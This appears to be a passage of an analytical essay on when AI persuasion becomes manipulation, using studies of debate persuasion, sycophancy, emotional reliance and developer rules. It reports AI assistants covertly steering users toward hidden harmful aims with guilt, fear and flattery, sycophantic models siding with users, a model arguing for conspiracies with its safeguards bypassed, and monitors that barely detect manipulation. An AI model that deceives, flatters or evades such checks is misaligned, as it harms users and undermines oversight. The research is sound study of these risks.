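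The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. The debaters typically took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than the coached debaters.

Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three possible reasons. Each claim might add a little to the case. With more claims, the model might be more likely to hit on the one that matters to a particular person. Or people might treat a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. If either of the first two is right, people are responding to reasons.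 If the third is right, they are judging the case by the number of reasons, and the model would fail the stricter reading of the argument condition, which requires the reasons themselves to change people's minds.

Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade faster, so if the AI had merely overwhelmed people, its effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders' effect. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. The AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did, which is some indirect evidence that it didn't only overwhelm people. But both effects had mostly gone, and nobody yet knows what happens when people talk to a persuasive assistant every week.

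People were also very bad at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. People felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

The human persuaders in these comparisons were strangers typing to paid participants, and a councillor whom voters have known for years might do better than a debating champion. Some models were more accurate than the humans, though others were much less so. If an accurate model replaces a misleading leaflet, voters could end up better informed even though the model is more persuasive.

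### What a reader of the transcript could find

Suppose Ruth has asked an assistant whether she needs flood insurance and decides against it. She shows the conversation to her niece, who wants to know whether the assistant gave her good reasons. Several different things could have gone wrong:

| Problem | Example | Could the niece find it? |
|---|---|---|
| False claim | The assistant says the river has never reached Ruth's street | Yes, if she checks the old maps |
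| One-sided selection | It gives ten accurate examples of insurers refusing to pay and none of insurers paying | Only if she finds out what is missing |
| Flattery | It tells Ruth that she understands the river better than any engineer | Usually, though Ruth may not see it |
| Hidden aim | The developer wants Ruth to spend the money on something it sells | Probably not from the text alone |

False claims are the easiest to prove, but checking for them takes time. The unrestricted AI made 37 claims on average against the human persuaders. If the assistant made as many and the niece spent five minutes on each, she would need about three hours to check a conversation that took Ruth 15 minutes. An automated fact-checker would be much quicker.

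All ten examples in the one-sided answer are accurate, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong with it. The persuasion experiments have the same problem, because the researchers gave each model a side to argue for, and even a perfectly accurate model would have chosen facts to suit that side. Voters expect this from a politician, but Ruth probably expects her assistant to mention whatever matters, as the town's engineer would. The niece could check whether it did by asking it to make the case for buying insurance and seeing whether any important new facts come up.

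The niece might find flattery easy to recognise, since she isn't the person it was meant to please. But some praise is deserved, and she may not be able to tell which from a single conversation. If the assistant also tells a neighbour with the opposite opinion that he understands the river better than any engineer, the problem is obvious, but she would need to see both conversations to notice it.

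Hidden aims are the hardest to find. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had an assistant steer people toward a harmful goal without revealing it. Two of the researchers then read 100 of its replies and tried to identify the manipulative tactics and aims. Their agreement with each other was between 0.35 and 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model did the same task, and its agreement with the researchers was no higher than 0.11. Unlike the niece, the researchers knew that the assistant was manipulative and had a list of the tactics it might use.

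### Telling people while it happens

Smith and colleagues tested whether warnings would protect people during a conversation. They had 488 Americans ask the assistant for advice on everyday topics such as managing money, where it might nudge them toward high-risk decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that warned them after the third reply that the assistant could be manipulative. It also labelled replies that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Participants could click a label to see the phrase that triggered it, the name of the tactic, how it might work on them, and the hidden aim it might serve.

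On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the warnings moved 15.3 points toward the belief the assistant was promoting. People with the warnings moved 3.3 points, which is 78% less. They also rated the assistant less ethical and its advice more biased.

This is a large effect, but the interface relied on information that ordinary users don't have. Before each reply, the assistant planned its tactic and aim, and DISARM took its labels from that plan. The researchers tried having a model work out the labels from the text, but gave up because the results were so poor. A developer could perhaps build such labels into its own assistant, if the assistant's plans reliably matched what it was doing, but someone outside the company couldn't.

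It is also unclear whether the warnings helped people judge reasons or just made them suspicious. Everyone in the experiment talked to a manipulative assistant, so distrusting all of its advice would have worked. To tell the difference, researchers would need to attach similar warnings to an honest assistant. If people then ignored accurate flood maps too, the warnings would have hindered education as well as manipulation.

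In the group with warnings, people argued with the substance of the advice in 28% of their messages and challenged the assistant's motives in fewer than 5%. In about 40% they carried on as normal, and people who did this more often tended to move further toward the assistant's goal. This could be because arguing back protects people, or because people who were already hard to persuade argue more.

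### The developers' own rules

*On OpenAI's Model Spec* records that the first Model Spec, which OpenAI published in 2024, included "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among its default behaviours. Read literally, this rule forbids education as well as manipulation. If Ruth said that the river had never reached her street, the assistant could mention the old maps but shouldn't try to convince her that it had.

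OpenAI later replaced this with a principle called "Seek the truth together", which it said involves avoiding "steering users with an agenda" while helping them make their own decisions. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) treats concealing relevant facts and selectively emphasising some viewpoints as forms of steering. In this respect it is stricter than Mansbridge's argument condition, which is difficult to apply to speakers who leave things out. OpenAI admits in the same document that its production models "do not yet fully reflect" it.

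The rule about agendas covers the assistant's own agenda, but a political campaign could supply one. thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists, among the restrictions in an earlier version, a rule against facilitating "the targeted manipulation of political views". The persuasion experiments suggest that targeting is the part a campaign could most easily do without, since information about the person added less than half a point, while an instruction to use facts added more than two. GPT-4o followed that instruction, even though its accuracy fell when it did.

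Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, says Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and well-reasoned argument. Claude may appeal to emotions only when the appeal is accurate and relevant, and it shouldn't exploit psychological weaknesses. This is very close to the argument condition. The constitution adds a useful rule of thumb: if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, it may well be manipulating them. This rule is aimed at the hidden motives that Ruth's niece couldn't find in the transcript. But the model has to apply the rule to itself, and Williams and colleagues' experiments gave reason to doubt a model's account of its own motives.

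Both companies' rules mainly cover what an assistant tells people and why, so an assistant might follow them and still give Ruth 37 accurate, relevant and balanced facts faster than she could think about them. Developers could slow the assistant down. When Hackenburg and colleagues did this, the AI lost its advantage over the debaters, but people also enjoyed the conversations less, thought its arguments were weaker and felt they had learned less. A company that trains its assistant on users' ratings would probably end up with the fast version.

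## Whether the change serves the user, and who can say

People enjoyed the fast assistant more than the slow one, and perhaps it served them better. Mansbridge's interest condition depends on what they would want if they were well informed. The easiest way to find out is to ask them afterwards, but by then the assistant may have changed them.

### Why later approval is weak evidence

Education and manipulation can both end in approval, as with the sale of the swimming pool. Approval is evidence of honest advice only if people who got such advice approve more often than people who didn't.

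Suppose an assistant gives good advice to 100 users and flatters another 100. Later, 90 of the well-advised users and 80 of the flattered ones say they are glad they asked. Of these 170 satisfied users, 53% got good advice, barely more than the 50% we would have guessed without asking anyone. If people prefer flattery, so that 80 of the well-advised users and 90 of the flattered ones are satisfied, the share falls to 47%. The company would then receive 30 complaints, 20 of them about good advice. Training the assistant to avoid whatever people complained about would mostly remove good advice.

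We can't ignore what people think later, because their earlier opinions are a poor standard once they have learned something. The boy who came to love his piano lessons knows more about the piano than he did at the first one. Kanwal and Tran therefore make later approval, which they call "reflective endorsement", one of their requirements for an assistant. At the end of some period, the person looks back on everything that happened, and the developer has to keep her dissatisfaction below a set limit. But the case of Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, would easily meet this requirement, since he ends up content. Kanwal and Tran's other requirements include a limit on how much a system may change someone.

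Approval is better evidence that a change serves the user when she knows how the assistant influenced her, has tried the alternatives, and has had time to think. Most ratings of assistants meet none of these conditions.

### Flattery that people rate highly

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, studied what happens when an assistant takes the user's side in a quarrel. They used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had answered yes to every one. On average, in 51% of cases, the 11 language models tested, including GPT-5 and GPT-4o, told the poster that they were not at fault.

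The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read an AI response that either supported them or told them they were wrong. In the other, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's behaviour either as justified or as unjustified. This is how people who got the agreeing assistant compared with those who got the disagreeing one:

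| Outcome | Imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the response's quality | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trust in the assistant's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Trust in its morality | 6% higher | 9% higher |
| Willingness to use it again | 13% higher | 13% higher |

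People called the agreeing assistant "objective" and "fair" about as often as they did the disagreeing one. The agreeing assistant was also less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or how things might have looked to them. A user could easily miss this omission, because the assistant could leave out the other side without saying anything false.

The experiments compare agreement with disagreement rather than with balanced advice. An assistant that calls every user's behaviour unjustified is not a good adviser either, and some of the difference may come from it putting people off. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately asked for ambiguous quarrels, so nobody knew who had been right, and some participants may have had no reason to apologise. The imagined quarrels are better evidence of bad advice because a Reddit forum had judged them, although the forum can be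 wrong too.

Training on such ratings is a problem even if we don't know who was right. People preferred the assistant that agreed with them, and presumably would have done so whether or not they deserved the support. Cheng and colleagues suggest that people may like flattery less once they can see it. A company could test this by showing users what the assistant tells the other person in the quarrel before asking for a rating.

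The other person also has a stake in this, because he may be waiting for an apology. Mansbridge's interest condition leaves him out because it covers only the person influenced.

### A month of daily conversations

Eight messages about a quarrel can change what someone thinks of it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a longer study run with OpenAI, examined whether regular ChatGPT use also changes whom people want to talk to. In the study, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics, or anything they liked. At the start and end, participants said whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and they could pick more than one answer.

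| Daily topic | Chose AI, before | Chose AI, after | Chose a human, before | Chose a human, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

The groups differed at the start despite the random assignment, but even after the researchers adjusted for this, the personal group moved further than the non-personal group. The change in people's preferences depended on what they talked about with the assistant, and daily use alone was not enough to cause it.

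Most people still wanted to talk to a human. In the personal group, the two shares at the end add up to 115.5%, so at least 15% of people must have chosen both the assistant and their friends, rather than replacing their friends with it.

Some of this could be education. A person who has never confided in an assistant learns what it is like by trying it for a month. Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments in which people spent five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either an AI or another participant. People who had asked for a human but got the AI found it more supportive than they had expected.

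However, people's preferences afterwards depended on which partner the researchers had given them. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. Connolly judged a person's interests by what she would choose after experiencing both options, and these people had experienced only one. If similar people would want similar things after trying both, at least one group ended up with the wrong preference. The human was also a stranger typing short replies, so the experiments provide little evidence about how an assistant compares with a friend.

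In the month-long study, people who more often shared their problems, or whose assistant more often validated their feelings, were more likely to choose AI at the end. This doesn't show that validation caused the change, because someone who is warming to an assistant will probably tell it more and get more sympathy in return. "Validation" also covers both acknowledging that a bereaved person is sad and telling an angry person that she is right to be furious.

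To call the shift education, we would need to know that people had formed an accurate idea of what the assistant was good for, and that they would keep their new preference after fairly comparing the assistant with their friends. The shift would be manipulation if the assistant had won them over with flattery, or by hinting that their friends wouldn't understand. If they had just got used to the assistant, the shift would be neither.

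The survey answers can't distinguish these cases. They don't show whether the assistant gave good advice, what the participants' friends would have said, or whether anyone actually confided in friends less. The final survey came at the end of the month, so we don't know whether the preference lasted. Only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled were left in the analysis, and many of the others had missed daily tasks. People who disliked talking to an assistant about their lives may have been the first to stop.

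### Hidden aims that help and hidden aims that harm

The assistant in the month-long study had no instructions to persuade people, but Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, gave an assistant secret aims and varied whether the aim was good for the user. Their 1,035 participants each chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing or what to do about feeling lonely, and discussed it with GPT-4o.

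Some participants got an assistant with a harmful aim, such as making a lonely person depend on it, and others got one with a helpful aim, such as encouraging healthy ways to cope. The instructions were otherwise identical. Both assistants had to steer the user in secret and could use tactics such as fear, guilt, flattery and appeals to authority. Other participants talked to a neutral assistant. Each of the three assistants was tested with and without personal information about the user, which makes six conditions.

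Before and after the conversation, participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100. For the lonely user, it was "AI can provide emotional or mental health support". Across the six conditions, the average size of the change was 15.7 points, but the median change was close to zero because some ratings rose and others fell. In a smaller experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the average size was 15.8 points.

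Giving the assistant a harmful aim about doubled the odds that someone moved toward the harmful belief. If 40% of people would otherwise have moved that way, for example, doubling the odds would raise this to 57%. But the average of 15.7 points pools all the conditions, so we can't tell from it whether harmful aims moved people further than helpful ones, or whether either moved them further than neutral advice did.

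If helpful and harmful assistants influenced people equally, we couldn't tell from the size of a change whether it was good for them. Research on conspiracy theories suggests this can happen. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory with Americans who were unsure about it. With its safeguards bypassed, the model raised belief in the theory as effectively as it lowered it. In experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, Kachra, Hawkins and colleagues (2026) found that a model instructed to manipulate people could change their behaviour as well as their beliefs.

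It can also be hard to tell whether a change helps or harms the user. Many people do get some emotional support from AI, so a user who comes to agree with that statement may have learned something true, even if the assistant's goal was to make her depend on it. The researchers had to decide in advance which beliefs were harmful, and a participant might reasonably disagree.

An assistant that hides its aim and uses guilt to influence the user is still manipulative by the argument condition, even if the aim is helpful. Its conduct resembles the representative's useful lie about the flood risk. Shen and colleagues told participants what the hidden aim was before asking whether it was morally wrong. Asking for someone's approval after this disclosure is much better than asking straight after the conversation.

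Shen and colleagues also tested several automated methods for judging manipulation and persuasion in text. The scores were almost unrelated to how much people's views changed. The best, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. So Ruth's niece might find a guilt trip in every reply and still not know whether it had affected her aunt. Language models did better when the researchers asked them to predict the change, with correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. These predictions could help a developer limit how much its assistant influenced people, but they would often be wrong about any one person.

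### A limit on how far preferences can move

Kanwal and Tran propose a limit of this kind, which they call bounded influence. They compare what a person would come to want if she used the assistant with what she would come to want under some baseline, such as not using it. The difference at time *t* is:

Δ(*t*) = *d*(E[θₜ | π], E[θₜ | π₀])

Here θₜ is her preferences at time *t*, π is the assistant's behavior, and π₀ is the baseline. E is the average over possible outcomes, and *d* measures the distance between the two averages. The developer limits the sum of the differences over the whole period to a budget *B*, and the difference at any one time to a maximum δ.

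Suppose we measure how much two people want to rely on an assistant, on a scale from 0 to 100. Both end up 8 points above the baseline after four weeks, but one gets there gradually and the other all at once:

| Difference from baseline | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 20 |
| Sudden change | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 32 |

A budget of 25 allows the gradual change but not the sudden one, while a maximum of 10 points at any one time allows both. As Kanwal and Tran write it, this maximum limits how far someone is from the baseline, although they describe it as a limit on speed. To limit speed, a developer would have to cap how much that distance grows each week. A cap of 3 points a week would allow the gradual change and rule out the sudden one.

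The budget also penalises influence for lasting. If a lesson moves Ruth by 2 points and she never forgets it, it adds 2 to her total every week, and the total exceeds the budget of 25 in week 13. If she forgot the lesson after a month, it would have added only 8. The developer could set a larger budget for a longer period, but forgettable lessons would still use up less of it.

The main objection is that limiting the size of the change restrains good teaching as much as manipulation. Suppose the old flood maps raise Ruth's interest in insurance from 20 to 80. If the baseline is what her interest would be without the assistant, this 60-point change is far over the limit. But an assistant could nudge each of a million users 2 points toward its developer's own insurance policy and stay within the limits for weeks.

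Kanwal and Tran answer the first half of this by allowing baselines other than having no assistant. In education, they suggest comparing the system with a human tutor. A good human adviser would have shown Ruth the maps, so her interest would have risen to 80 under that baseline too. The difference is then zero, and an assistant that hid the maps from her would break the limit instead.

But somebody had to decide that a good adviser shows people the flood maps, and that kind of decision is much harder for personal advice. In the month-long study, the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 points in the personal group. That is 12.8 points more than in the non-personal group, where the share fell by 1.2, but only 2.1 points more than in the group that could discuss anything, where it rose by 9.5. These figures are for groups, while Kanwal and Tran's measure is for one person, but choosing an individual's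 baseline raises the same difficulty. Someone who thinks confiding in an assistant is bad for people will choose the baseline that makes the effect look large, so the dispute about people's interests becomes a dispute about the baseline.

Kanwal and Tran accept much of this. They say that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when people's existing preferences involve harm, as with addiction, and that someone has to make value judgments about which changes are improvements. They want developers to make those judgments openly. This would be a real gain, since critics could argue with a published baseline.

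They also propose that an assistant shouldn't increase the factual errors on which people base their preferences. This rule would prohibit exaggerating the flood risk, however little that changed anyone's views. It would not prohibit telling a user she had every right to be angry, because they limit the rule to factual errors and exclude moral disagreements.

I think the best case for limiting the size of a change is as a precaution, just as a speed limit makes drunk drivers less dangerous without identifying them. It also slows careful drivers, but people accept this where the danger is great enough. If an assistant changes someone slowly, she has more time to talk to other people and notice what is happening. Kanwal and Tran suggest stricter requirements for systems that remember their users and talk to them for years, where a limit would matter most.

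### Preferring the assistant to friends

Suppose a woman called Maya used to take her problems at work to two friends. After six months with an AI assistant, she asks it first and often asks nobody else. She would have been sorry to hear this before she started, but now she is glad, because the assistant is available at midnight and never seems bored.

This could have happened in different ways. Perhaps the assistant asks what her colleagues might have been thinking and sometimes tells her she was wrong, while her friends always told her to quit. Or perhaps it always takes her side, and she stopped asking her friends after one of them said she was being rude to people at work.

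| Whose preferences we use | Balanced assistant | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Maya before she used it | Objects | Objects |
| Maya now | Approves | Approves |
| Maya if she were well informed | Probably approves | Probably objects |

We can tell the two cases apart by Maya's informed preference, but not by her earlier or present opinion. Finding out her informed preference takes some work. She could describe her latest quarrel to the assistant again, this time as if she were the colleague, and see whether it also takes the colleague's side. She could look back at what happened when she followed its advice. She could also take her problems to her friends again for a month and compare their help directly with the assistant's.

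Even then, Maya might not have a clear answer, because asking friends for advice is also a way of staying close to them. She could learn that the assistant gives better advice and still wish she had kept asking her friends, or she could decide she would rather talk to them about something more cheerful than work. She won't find out how much asking them matters to her by learning more about the assistant.

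Other people know things that Maya doesn't. The company can compare her conversations with thousands of others and see whether the assistant flatters everyone, but it has a commercial interest in keeping her. Her friends remember what she was like before, though they may simply miss her. Researchers can measure what happens to people on average. None of them can decide for her whether the change was good, but they could give her much of the information she needs. The company could start by telling her how often its assistant disagrees with people.

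### Answering back, comparing and leaving

If we can't settle what Maya would want, we can still check the conditions for a good exchange. The first is a chance to reply, and Maya does well on it. When she objects, the assistant answers within seconds and she can object again, which few voters ever get to do with a representative.

But Maya's objection may have no effect beyond that conversation, because the underlying model stays the same unless the company uses her reply in later training. If only a thumbs-down reaches training, it carries about as little information as a vote, since the company can't tell whether the advice was wrong or merely unwelcome. And if Maya gives a thumbs-down whenever the assistant criticises her, she may make later versions less honest and more inclined to give in to her, which wouldn't answer her objection.

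Rivals have a harder time than in politics, because Maya's conversations are private. She could paste one into another company's assistant and ask for a second opinion, but that assistant might flatter her too, since Cheng and colleagues found flattery in models from several companies. The companies are in a similar position to the two candidates who kept quiet about taxes, because an assistant that tells users when they are wrong may lose them to a competitor that doesn't.

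Unlike the councillor's opponent, researchers can send the same 2,000 quarrels to any public model and count how often its answers side with the user, as Cheng and colleagues did. This is a good check on the model's general behavior, but it can't show what answers Maya received, especially if training has led the model to respond differently to some users, as happened in Williams and colleagues' experiments.

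Maya can also stop using the assistant whenever she likes. She might lose the record of everything she has told it, and another assistant would have to start again. The larger loss may be that she has fewer people to go back to. If she hasn't called her friends for six months, they may have stopped expecting her to. The month-long study measured only what people said they preferred, so it doesn't show that anyone lost a friend this way, but the share choosing a human fell by ten points, which is a reason to study whether people do.

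Shi and colleagues suggest that when an assistant detects an emotional conversation, it could encourage the user to contact other people as well. This would make it easier for Maya to leave, though a company that makes money from her attention has little reason to want that. It would also produce better evidence than her ratings do, because if she took her next few problems to her friends and then came back to the assistant, she would at least have compared the two.
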